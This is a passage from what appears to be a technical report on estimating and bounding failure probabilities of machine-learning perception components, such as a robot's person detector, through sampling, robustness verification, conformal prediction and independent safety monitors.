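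Quota samples give reliable estimates only if the selection within each group is close to random and the cases that never enter the sample resemble those that do. Nobody can check the second condition, because there are no data on the missing cases. For example, a set collected from the web cannot include a photograph that nobody has put online.

Goldman and Tsotsos express the resulting error in a formula. For a measured accuracy $\hat p$ and a true accuracy $\bar p$, the expected squared error is

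$$E\left[(\hat p-\bar p)^2\right] = E\left[\rho^2\right]\times\frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\times\sigma^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of images in the sample, $N$ is the number of possible images, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's accuracy from image to image. $\rho$ is the correlation between the model getting an image right and that image entering the sample. Random selection keeps $\rho$ so close to zero that the large $N$ cancels out. In their example, the sample contains half of all possible images and $\rho$ is about 0.1. The estimate is then only as accurate as one from a random sample of 100 images, with an average error of up to 5 percentage points.

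Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that testers would need half of all possible images to be confident of coming within 5 points, but this does not follow. They cite a limit under which $\rho^2$ cannot exceed $n/(N-n)$, so the correlation $\rho$ cannot be 0.1 when the sample is a tiny fraction of the population. A better measure of the bias is how likely images that the model gets wrong are to enter the test set, relative to images that it gets right. If they are a tenth as likely, the measured error rate is about a tenth of the true one, however many images exist. An engineer could allow for this bias with a safety factor of ten, but would need evidence that the bias is no worse. Goldman and Tsotsos are right that the sample itself cannot provide this evidence.

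This bias also occurs in practice. They cite classifiers that did much worse on new test sets collected in the same way as the originals. They also cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of ten.

### Field recordings, known weights and narrow domains

Goldman and Tsotsos allow for exceptions where testers can record the process that generates the images. Their example is every X-ray that one hospital takes in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, this set serves as a random sample for that hospital. To apply the result to other hospitals nearby, testers must assume that the X-rays there follow the same distribution.

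The robot's camera is a similar case, because it covers one place and its maker can record approaches in ordinary service. Something other than the model, such as the existing safety scanner, has to trigger the recording, because a recorder that starts when the model detects a person would leave out every approach the model missed. The choice of factories also matters, since a thousand robots in three factories provide plenty of recordings but little evidence about the other factories where the robot will be used.

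Testers can also divide operation into conditions, test each one and weight the results by how often each condition occurs. Suppose 90 per cent of approaches happen in good light, 9 per cent at dusk and 1 per cent against glare. Goldman and Tsotsos object that the weights have to come from an outside source, such as a census, and that no census of images exists. This objection is weak for the robot's lighting, since testers can count the approaches in each condition with a light meter and a scanner. Their stronger objection is that weighting does not remove bias within a condition. If every test approach at dusk involves a person standing upright, the results will not show how the function performs when people crouch, even if dusk has the correct weight.

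Weighting also affects how many tests are needed. With 1,000 failure-free tests in each of the three conditions, the overall failure probability could still be as high as 0.0027 at 95 per cent confidence, because the undetected failures might all occur in good light. If the testers divide the same 3,000 tests in proportion to the weights, the bound falls to 0.001. Extra tests in glare help to find faults there, but they leave fewer tests for the condition with the largest weight.

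A narrowly specified operational design domain (ODD) leaves fewer conditions to sample. In the closed cell, the designers might prescribe constant lighting and one type of overall. Goldman and Tsotsos find that larger domains require more assumptions, which also favours a narrow one. However, a list of permitted conditions does not include their frequencies, and Pai calls a careful description of the input probabilities a key requirement when defining an ODD. The factory also has to keep to the domain. If a lamp in the cell is broken during one entry in a hundred, those entries fall outside the tested conditions.

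Goldman and Tsotsos's argument therefore defeats safety claims based on images from the web, but not those based on random recordings from a well-defined workplace. For the robot, the testers still need 24 million such recordings. Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy. This may expose a model that recognises ships by the water around them, but it does not produce a failure probability for the fault tree.

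### Adding up failures cell by cell

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to get more out of each recorded case. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate the probability of a wrong classification as

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $\text{Op}_i$ is the probability that an input falls into cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the model gets an input from that cell wrong.

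They demonstrate the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a model classifies points in a unit square. They first measure how close together points of different classes lie, then divide the square into 250 × 250 cells, small enough that each should contain only one class. To estimate how often inputs fall into each cell, they use kernel density estimation, which spreads each recorded point into a smooth probability distribution and adds these distributions together.

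In the third step, Dong and colleagues draw random points in each cell and count the model's errors, which requires a correct label for each cell. If a cell contains recorded points, they use the label of those points. If the labels conflict, they cautiously set the cell's failure probability to 1. Empty cells are the most difficult, and for these they use the label that the model itself predicts most often. Finally, they add up the weighted results and calculate an upper confidence limit from the variances.

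The table compares their results with the models' ordinary error rates. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs. Adversarial training means training on images altered to mislead the model.

| Data and training | Error rate on the test set | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 0.0180 | 0.0049 |
| MNIST, normal | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
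| MNIST, adversarial | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

If the test points are a random sample of operation, their error rate is an unbiased estimate of $\lambda$, so the differences need an explanation. Dong and colleagues attribute the low value for the square to the model's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. The treatment of empty cells may also contribute. The correct label for an empty cell is decided by a vote of the model's own answers, so if the model gets every point in the cell wrong in the same way, the cell counts as free of failures. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails in such regions and suggest asking people to label them.

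The confidence limit for the square is also doubtful. The paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.004899, but its formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives about 0.0088. The published limit is correct only if the value reported as the variance is the standard deviation.

Images have far too many dimensions for a complete set of cells. A 256-by-256 colour image has 196,608 values, and splitting the range of each value in half would give a number of cells about 59,000 digits long. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to between 8 and 16 numbers and estimate the frequencies in that compressed space. They test only a sample of cells, each consisting of small alterations to one image, and treat this sampling as the only important source of uncertainty.

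These shortcuts bring back the problem that the method was meant to address, because the cells lie around images already collected, and a condition missing from the data has no cell. The method also appears to count frequency twice. It picks images at random from the dataset, which already favours common kinds, and then weights them by their estimated frequency. If one kind of image makes up 90 per cent of the data and another 10 per cent, and both occupy equally large regions, the rarer kind gets a weight of about 1 per cent. This would help explain why the MNIST estimate is fifty times lower than the error rate.

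For CIFAR-10, the estimate is higher than the error rate because the normally trained model fails on many slightly altered images. Whether these failures matter depends on how often a camera produces such alterations, but the method assumes that all alterations within a cell are equally likely. Adversarial training cut the estimate by two-thirds but nearly doubled the model's errors on the original images.

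Dong and colleagues also tried the method on two robots. In a simulated tank, an underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel. Adversarial training reduced its detection score from 0.92 to 0.85 (1 is perfect) but improved its estimated reliability. A real ground vehicle had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its score from 0.99 to 0.80, and they warn that a loss this large may make the detector less reliable overall. They list seven assumptions behind the method and doubt that any equally rigorous method could work with weaker ones.

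### Wrong labels

Labeling errors limit how accurately a test can measure a model's errors. If an annotator marks a coat rack as a person, a model that correctly ignores it is counted as having missed someone. When one label in a thousand is wrong in this way, even a perfect model has a measured miss rate of about 10⁻³.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it hides misses. Suppose annotators overlook the person in ten of 10,000 recorded approaches, perhaps because the person is almost invisible in the dark. The model is likely to miss the same people. If it misses eight of the ten and nobody else, the testers record no misses, although the true miss rate is 8 × 10⁻⁴. Without further evidence, they have to add the share of overlooked people to their upper bound. For the robot, one overlooked person in eight million approaches would use up the whole budget.

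Checking the labels only where they disagree with the model makes this bias worse. It removes the false misses caused by coat racks but skips the images in which the annotator and the model both missed the same person. To find those images, testers need a second source that does not depend on the camera image, such as a laser scanner or a pressure mat. Labels are most reliable in staged tests, where testers know a person is present because they sent one, but field recordings have the most realistic mix of situations.

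### Carrying doubt about the data into the claim

An engineer who suspects that the data are incomplete or mislabelled can still report a miss rate with a narrow confidence interval, because the usual formulas have no place for this suspicion. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, provide one with subjective logic, a form of probability calculus in which an opinion consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. The three always add up to 1. For $r$ successes and $s$ failures, they are

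$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2}\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2}\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

More test cases reduce the uncertainty. If a model detects the person in 1,900 test cases and misses the person in 100, the detection rate is 95 per cent, and the opinion has a belief of 0.949, a disbelief of 0.050 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

The engineer can then add uncertainty for doubt about the dataset's quality. One standard method multiplies belief and disbelief by the degree of trust in the data and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. With a trust of 0.9, the opinion in the example becomes 0.854 belief, 0.045 disbelief and 0.101 uncertainty. More test cases from the same dataset cannot bring the uncertainty below 0.1, whereas an ordinary confidence interval would keep shrinking.

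Herd and Burton also combine the main measurement with secondary evidence, such as the model's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. In an example from Fraunhofer, a measured detection rate of 98 per cent falls to a cautious estimate of 96 per cent, and to about 95 per cent once the calibration evidence is included. The miss rate therefore rises from 2 to about 5 per cent. *CUBICS* (2026) takes up the related idea of estimating performance separately for different situations.

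The engineer must still judge how far to trust the data, and at high safety levels that judgement determines the result. An engineer who is 99.9 per cent sure of the robot's data still has an uncertainty of at least 0.001. If this is cautiously counted as possible misses, it is at least 8,000 times the budget. Subjective logic requires the engineer to state this doubt, but only better data can reduce it.

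### Drift after release

Even a perfectly random sample represents only the period in which the testers took it. Suppose the factory later introduces a new protective suit and leaves the model unchanged. If 2 per cent of approaches involve someone wearing the suit, and the model misses 10 per cent of these people, the suits add 2 × 10⁻³ to the miss rate. At four approaches an hour, the model misses about one more person every five days.

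Burton argues that no safety argument can be perfect at design time, so manufacturers have to monitor performance in the field and check whether their assumptions about the environment still hold. When misses are rare, counting them is too slow a way to do this. If drift raised the robot's miss rate to ten times the allowed rate, a single robot would still miss only once in 200,000 hours.

SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead measures the statistical distance between a model's inputs in operation and its training data. One such measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one set of values must move to match the other. If every image becomes ten brightness levels darker, the distance is ten levels. The comparison doesn't require labels, so it can run during operation.

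Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, connect SafeML to a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probability depends on the variables leading to it. Their example is a simulated platoon of vehicles that reads speed-limit signs. For each image, SafeML compares the red, green and blue values with those of the training images for the predicted sign. It flags the image if, for any colour, a difference this large would arise by chance in at most 1 per cent of cases. The network combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensors to calculate the probabilities of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

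| SafeML result | Speed relative to the limit read from the sign | Probability of "fully safe" | Probability of "critical ML failure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Below | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Not flagged | Above | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Flagged | Below | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Flagged | Above | 0.03 | 0.42 |

A flag therefore makes the critical state the most probable one, even when the vehicle's speed and distance look normal, and the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control that does not rely on the sign.

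The probabilities are useful for choosing an action, but they are not measured failure rates. The network receives only a yes-or-no flag, so a slight shift and a drastic one have the same effect. In two of the eight flagged cases that Arshadizadeh and colleagues list, the model had classified the sign correctly, but the network still gave the critical state a probability of 0.54 or 0.42. They consider such false alarms harmless because the fallback is safe. They also report that SafeML occasionally fails to flag an error. Even without a flag, the network gives the critical state a probability of 0.04, which is far too high to compare with a SIL limit.

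The experiment used individual misclassified images, some very dark, from a public collection of German traffic signs rather than a gradual change over months, so it does not show how well the method would detect the new suits at the robot. A person fills only part of the image, so a different suit may barely change the overall distribution of colours. Repainting the factory wall is harmless but may change the distribution a lot.

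Once engineers have confirmed a change, their next step depends on what kind it is. If familiar conditions have only become more or less frequent, the engineers can weight the existing test results by the new frequencies. But the new suits were not in the test set, so the testers have to collect new cases with people wearing them.

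## Setting parameters for robustness checks and formal proofs

A recorded approach shows the model one version of a scene. On another day the lamp may be slightly dimmer or the camera sensor noisier, and testers cannot record every variant. In a robustness check, they alter the recorded images and test whether the model's output changes. Engineers can make this check stricter in four ways.

| Parameter | Stricter setting | Main cost |
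|---|---|---|
| Type and size of the perturbation, meaning the change to the input | Larger changes, or more kinds of change | Fewer models pass, and proofs become harder |
| Permitted share of violations | Fewer altered images may change the answer | More samples |
| Confidence level | A lower chance of passing by luck | Somewhat more samples |
| Part of the input space covered | More starting images, up to every possible input | More computation |

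None of these parameters is a failure probability per demand or per hour, so an engineer cannot derive them from the SIL alone.

### Local robustness

A model $f$ is locally robust around an image $x'$ if no permitted change to that image alters its answer:

$$\|x-x'\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; f(x)=f(x')$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the perturbation, measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, while the L1 norm adds up the changes to all pixels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.01 lets every pixel become lighter or darker by up to a hundredth of the scale.

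A verifier either proves such a property for every input in the region or returns a counterexample, according to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025). Webb, Rainforth and colleagues point out in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) that the problem is NP-hard, so the computation required is likely to grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

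A robustness proof covers far more images than any test, but it does not give a failure probability for the safety function. It shows that the model's answers are consistent with one another, not that they are correct. If the model misses the person in the original image, a successful proof shows that it also misses the person in every altered version the proof covers.

Testers can avoid this by checking the original answers too. Suppose they draw one image at random from each of 299 randomly chosen approaches, the model detects the person in every image, and a verifier proves robustness around each one. The zero-failure rule then gives 95 per cent confidence that the model misses, or could be made to miss by a permitted change, fewer than 1 per cent of such images. This result is stronger than that of a plain test, but it takes just as many approaches. The proofs do not replace further cases,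 because the next person to walk up to the robot will not produce a near copy of a recorded image. Even a one-pixel camera shift can change the brightness along the edge of a dark jacket by far more than 0.01.

Raising $\varepsilon$ does not solve this problem. At an L∞ limit of 0.5, perturbations can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no model that ever distinguishes a person from an empty floor could be robust around all images. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, contrasts norm-bounded perturbations with practical ones such as rain, fog and objects that people have altered. It adds that formal verification often cannot handle the practical ones because they have no analytical form.

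Robustness to input changes of one size may not carry over to another size. Webb and colleagues tracked a network for handwritten digits during training that made it robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its robustness to changes of 0.2 also improved, but its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

### Estimating the probability of a violation

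A model that fails a proof may fail on a single altered image or on half of them. Webb and colleagues therefore estimate how probable a violation is. They define a function $s(x)$ that is negative when the model behaves correctly and reaches zero when it violates the property. They also choose an input model, such as uniform random noise within the permitted range. To do so they use multi-level splitting, a form of rare-event simulation that divides the probability into larger factors:

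$$P(s(X)\ge 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\big(s(X)\ge L_k \mid s(X)\ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

The levels $L_k$ rise from minus infinity to zero. The program first draws, say, 10,000 altered images and keeps the 10% closest to a violation. It makes 10,000 new images by copying and randomly changing these, discards changes that fall below the level already reached, and repeats the selection. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. If there are six such rounds and an eighth of the images in the seventh are violations, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.125 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁷.

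Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found a violation for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling missed eight of them despite drawing 10¹⁰ samples, which took about three minutes per property. Neither method reported a violation for any of the other 328.

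When the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, the program stops and returns zero. That result is statistical evidence, not a proof, and Webb and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate when an adversary is searching for a single input that deceives the model.

The 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ in the example is a probability over random noise added to a single image. The robot's error budget happens to have the same value, but it is a probability over approaches. To estimate a probability over approaches from probabilities over noise, engineers have to use noise that resembles the camera's and average over images from the operational profile, as Dong and colleagues attempt to do with their cells.

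### Sample sizes for a chosen violation probability

Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, offer a toolbox that works in the opposite direction. The user chooses the permitted violation probability $\Delta$ and the confidence $1-\beta$, and the toolbox calculates the number of samples. One of its two methods, scenario optimization, uses

$$N \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1\right)$$

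For $\Delta$ = 0.001 and a confidence of 99.9 per cent, this formula gives 12,510 samples. The model passes if every sample satisfies the requirement, which makes this a zero-failure test. The exact rule for such a test requires only 6,905 samples, so the formula is conservative. The other method tolerates some violations and estimates their share to within a chosen error. It uses the same formula that Pai obtains from Hoeffding's inequality, and needs 3,800,452 samples for an error of 0.001.

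If a model fails a requirement, SAVER calculates how far the user would have to relax it. In one example, a simulated aircraft steers along a runway using noisy camera images. It starts five metres from the centreline and should be within one metre of it after 100 metres in at least 90 per cent of runs, but it fails this requirement. The scenario method, which needs 126 runs, widens the limit to 2.25 metres. The other method uses 381 runs and widens it only to 1.9 metres, but its permitted error here is 0.1, so the aircraft may stay within 1.9 metres in as few as 80 per cent of runs. Either limit is a new requirement, and the safety engineers still have to decide whether the runway leaves enough room for it.

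More recent methods compute guaranteed bounds on the violation probability instead of sampling. In probabilistic branch and bound, a program divides the input region into pieces and tries to prove each piece entirely safe or unsafe. Suppose the safe pieces have a total probability of 0.90, the unsafe ones 0.04 and the undecided ones 0.06. The violation probability then lies between 0.04 and 0.10, and dividing the undecided pieces again can narrow this range. *BaB-prob* (2025) instead splits on preactivations, the values that enter the network's activation functions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) notes that the effort of dividing regions grows exponentially in high-dimensional spaces, which is a serious obstacle when the inputs are images. These bounds also depend on an assumed input distribution, as the sampling methods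 do.

### Conformal prediction

Some errors are a matter of degree. A detector may detect a railway signal but draw its box slightly too small or too far to the left, so that the next program processes the wrong part of the image. Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to such outputs. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) apply it to images taken from the train operator's viewpoint. They compare several detectors, select the most promising one, and adjust the height and width of its boxes to reach a preset probability of success. They call their dataset exploratory and the work a first step.

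In a simple version of the method, engineers take $n$ labelled calibration images that played no part in training. For each one they note how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole signal. They sort these numbers and use the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the margin for all future boxes. With 999 images and an error parameter $\alpha$ of 0.01, this is the 990th smallest. If $Y$ is the signal's true box and $C(X)$ is the set of boxes that fit inside the enlarged one, then

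$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This coverage guarantee holds for any detector, even a poor one, as long as the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Treating successive frames of one journey as separate cases violates this condition.

The guarantee holds on average over all images. If 5 per cent of the images show signals at night, the enlarged boxes could contain every signal by day and only 80 per cent of those at night, and the overall coverage would still be 99 per cent. A train that runs only at night would then have a failure rate of 20 times $\alpha$.

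An error budget would determine $\alpha$ directly. If a misplaced box were as serious as an overlooked runway sign, $\alpha$ would be 2 × 10⁻⁴. The engineers would then need at least 4,999 calibration images, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list and no finite margin is enough. The robot's budget would require 7,999,999 images. Both numbers are about a third of what a zero-failure test needs at 95 per cent confidence, but this is not a real saving, because the coverage guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With 4,999 images, the margin from a particular set has a 37 per cent chance of failing more often than $\alpha$ allows. To reduce this chance to 5 per cent, the engineers need 14,978 images, as many as the zero-failure test needs.

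A margin is also useless if the detector draws no box at all. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), another study of railway signalling, adds a related technique that limits the average of a chosen loss. If that loss is the share of signals missed, the engineers would adjust the decision threshold instead of the size of the box.

### Checking every input

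For some learned components, engineers can test every input and need no sampling. ACAS X, a planned collision-avoidance system for aircraft, looks up its advice to pilots in tables computed in advance. Even a heavily reduced table needs more than 2 GB, while a current flight-management computer has 512 MB of memory. A neural network can store the advice in far less space, but with some errors.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) combine the network with a list of its mistakes. They train the network on the whole table, run it on every entry and store each input it gets wrong, along with the correct advice. In flight, the software searches this list first and uses the network only if the input is not there. They built such Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb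 or descend.

| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Inputs the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored mistakes, calculated from these shares | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the original table on every input in the grid. A less accurate network would only make the list of mistakes longer. The error budget therefore needs no allowance for the network on these inputs, but it still needs one for the hardware that runs it.

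This is possible because each network has only three or four inputs, such as the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, each input takes a limited number of values, and the table gives the correct answer for every combination. The network never has to generalize to a new case, so Christensen and colleagues can train and test on the same data.

However, real aircraft fly between grid points, so the software rounds each measurement to the nearest one. The guarantee does not cover the effect of this rounding. The turning system has 41 bearing values, which are nine degrees apart if evenly spaced. An earlier Safety Net avoided the gaps by proving agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach. Agreement with the table also does not guarantee correct advice, because the Safety Net reproduces any errors in the table or in the position the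 instruments report.

The method does not carry over to camera images. Even at 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grey images, and nobody has a table of which ones show a person. Rounding does not help either. Two nearby bearings usually call for the same advice, but engineers could replace a camera image with the nearest stored one only if they showed that both contain the same people, which is the original detection problem.

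The robot's designers could still use a Safety Net downstream of the camera, for a small network that decides from a person's distance and speed whether to stop the arm. But the distance and speed would come from the image-recognition model, whose misses would remain in the error budget.

### Perturbation size and safety level

Neither Pai nor Kurzidem and colleagues cite a rule that ties the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ to a SIL, an ASIL or a DAL. Pai writes that the available aviation guidance does not clarify which metrics or metric values should follow from a safety objective. For machinery, Kurzidem and colleagues find only limited guidance on suitable metrics.

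Kurzidem and colleagues quote a numerical requirement, which they credit to ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terminology. It says that adding noise with an L1 norm below 0.001 to any clear image may cause the model to make at most 0.01 per cent new errors. They do not link these values to PL b, the performance level their detector has to reach, and anyone writing a rule to do so would have to justify several choices.

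The first is the unit of the limit. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change to one pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004. If the L1 norm is the sum over all pixels, even this change exceeds the limit of 0.001, so no altered image of this type falls within the limit and every model passes. If the limit applies to the average change per pixel, the changes to a greyscale image of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels may add up to 1,440. That is enough to turn a black patch of 37 by 37 pixels white, which could hide a distant person's head.

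The permitted share of new errors also needs justification. For the runway-sign detector, which may miss 12.4 per cent of images, another 0.01 per cent hardly matters. For the robot, 0.01 per cent would be 800 times the budget if each new error meant a missed approach. Testers can check the 0.01 per cent limit for random noise at 95 per cent confidence with 29,956 error-free images, but for worst-case noise they need a proof around each image.

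The size of the noise should depend on the camera and its surroundings, which do not change when a risk assessment calls for a higher SIL, so a higher SIL can only justify including rarer disturbances. Suppose the robot's images sometimes darken, the model is proven to detect people up to a darkening of $\varepsilon$, and the engineers assume that it misses everyone beyond that. They would then choose $\varepsilon$ so that the darkening exceeds it in at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ of approaches for SIL 2, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ for SIL 3. If the changes in brightness follow a normal distribution around zero, $\varepsilon$ must be 5.2 standard deviations for SIL 2 and 5.6 for SIL 3, an increase of only 8 per cent. If extreme darkening is more common, and the probability of exceeding a given size falls with the square of that size, $\varepsilon$ must be 3.2 times as large for SIL 3 as for SIL 2. A fixed table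 of perturbation sizes for each SIL could therefore not suit every camera, but a rule based on how often disturbances occur could.

### One budget for robustness and generalization

Pai proposes to account for disturbances within the failure probability itself. In his view, a model that fails on disturbed inputs reveals a gap in the operational design domain, which should have included those inputs and their frequencies. He divides the model's error into two parts:

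$$R_p(f) = R_p^{(r)}(f) + R_p^{(g)}(f)$$

The first part covers failures due to a lack of robustness, and the second covers all other failures on new inputs. For the runway signs, their sum may be at most 0.124 per image. Pai gives no values for the two parts and leaves the division to future work, but suggests expressing the first part in terms of how often abnormal inputs lead to failures.

Suppose water drops cover the lens during 2 per cent of taxi operations and cause the model to miss the sign in 60 per cent of the images taken then. If the engineers assign all misses in these operations to robustness, its share of the allowed miss rate per image is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, which leaves 0.112 for everything else. But drops stay on the lens, so the model can miss the same sign in image after image. If it misses 60 per cent of the affected signs in all 12 images and detects the others, the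 system overlooks 1.2 per cent of all signs, which is 60 times its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The engineers therefore have to divide the budget for whole signs as well as the budget for single images. If they reserve half of the whole-sign budget, 10⁻⁴, for drops on the lens, such drops may occur in at most one taxi operation in 6,000. If drops are more frequent, the aircraft needs a way to keep the lens dry or to detect that it is wet.

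## Monitors and redundancy that relax the learned component's target

The robot's budget of 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per approach assumes that only the camera's model can detect a person. If a laser scanner also monitors the floor, a miss by the model is dangerous only when the scanner misses the same person. Designers can develop the scanner to the full safety level, so the model needs no target, or they can split the error budget between both detectors, so each may fail more often than the function as a whole.

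### A monitor that carries the safety level

Suppose the scanner meets SIL 2 by itself and stops the arm whenever anything enters the danger zone. Morikawa and Matsubara argue that the learned component then counts as non-safety-related, while the monitor takes over the SIL or ASIL the component would otherwise have had. The model can still slow the arm early to avoid hard stops, but its errors only delay production. After retraining, the developers only have to repeat the integration test. Morikawa and Matsubara consider this concept the most applicable in practice of the five they compare, although the monitoring hardware adds cost.

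The monitor has to be sufficiently independent of the model. Engineers look for common causes that disable both, such as a shared power supply or dirt on a window in front of both sensors. They also look for cascading failures, such as the model's software using up the memory of a computer it shares with the monitor. The usual method is a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail, trace the consequences and remove the causes they find.

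A monitor that catches only some of the misses loosens the model's target without removing it. Its coverage $c$ is the share of the model's misses that it catches in time. With an hourly budget $B$ and a demand rate $D$, the model may miss an approach with a probability of at most

$$p \le \frac{B}{D\,(1-c)}$$

For the robot, coverage of 90 per cent raises the permitted probability to 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, and 99 per cent raises it to 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, or one approach in 80,000. Undetected downtime also limits coverage, so a scanner that is out of order 1 per cent of the time without being noticed can cover at most about 99 per cent of the misses.

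Coverage is measured only on the people the model misses, who may be unusual. A scanner whose beam runs 30 centimetres above the floor may detect 999 people out of 1,000 and miss only the one lying down. If half of the people the model misses are lying down, the scanner's coverage is at most 50 per cent, which relaxes the model's target by at most a factor of two.

High coverage is hard to measure by testing. To show 99 per cent coverage at 95 per cent confidence, testers need 299 misses by the model, and the scanner must catch them all. A model that misses one approach in 80,000 would take about 24 million approaches to produce 299 misses, as many as a direct test of the original budget requires. A monitor therefore helps most when engineers can justify its coverage from how it works, for example from the geometry of the laser beam.

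### Outputs that a monitor cannot check

Some outputs are easy to check. If a learned controller sets the arm's speed, a few lines of conventional code can compare that speed with a limit. But when a detector finds nobody in an image, its output contains nothing to compare. A monitor could flag a person who was detected a moment ago and is now missing from the output, but not someone the model never detected. To catch such a miss, the monitor would have to find people in images itself, which would require the same kind of model with the same kind of errors.

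The scanner avoids this problem because it only detects whether something is there, not whether it is a person. It therefore also stops the arm for pallets and trolleys, which may be why the factory wanted a camera. The designers could let the model cancel a stop when it recognises a pallet, but then a person whom the model mistakes for a pallet would be in danger again. A model that can overrule the monitor is part of the safety function and therefore needs an error budget.

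### Synergistic Simplex

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, face the same conflict in self-driving cars. Their work builds on the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified program supervises a complex, unverified one. In an earlier version for perception, a laser sensor and a conventional clustering algorithm watch for obstacles that the driving network has missed. Analysis of the algorithm shows that it will detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ whenever

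$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With illustrative values of 0.01 for $k$ and 0.2 metres for $b$, the monitor is certain to detect a half-metre obstacle up to 30 metres away. The car then has to drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. When the network misses an obstacle, the monitor brings the car to a full stop, but it also brakes for harmless objects beside the lane.

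The 2026 design lets the network and the monitor exchange information. The monitor can pass an obstacle's position to the driving software, which may plan a way around it. The monitor then checks the new plan and brakes if it is unsafe. The monitor also uses the network's lane detection to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for one in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

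Safety engineers normally forbid a verified monitor to use unverified outputs. Bansal and colleagues model the software as a network of functions along which faults can spread. They prove that the original guarantee still holds when the monitor uses a learned function, provided that no path connects that function, in either direction, with the obstacle detector being monitored. This excludes functions that feed the detector, because one fault could then disable both the detector and the monitor. It also excludes functions that depend on the detector's output, because those would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

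The guarantee also depends on working sensors, correct lane detection and stationary obstacles. Bansal and colleagues note that it still holds for obstacles moving away from the car, as on a motorway with separated carriageways. Pedestrians crossing the road remain an open problem.

They tested the use of lane data in a driving simulator with no other traffic, forcing the network to miss a parked obstacle.

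| System | Runs with a collision, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle near own lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Monitor with lane data | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither monitor let the car finish its route when the obstacle was in its lane. In a second simulator, whose planner could accept the monitor's constraints, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. No system has yet combined both exchanges.

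Ten runs without a collision bound the failure probability only at 26 per cent, so the safety claim rests on the proof and its assumptions. The assumption about lanes is the doubtful one. If the network misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane boundary, the earlier monitor still brakes, whereas the new one may take the obstacle for a harmless object in the next lane. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane fault causes an unsafe outcome, $f_2$ the probability that an unsupervised missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the probability that wrong lane data mislead the monitor. When both faults are present, the probability of an unsafe outcome is $f_1$ with the earlier monitor and

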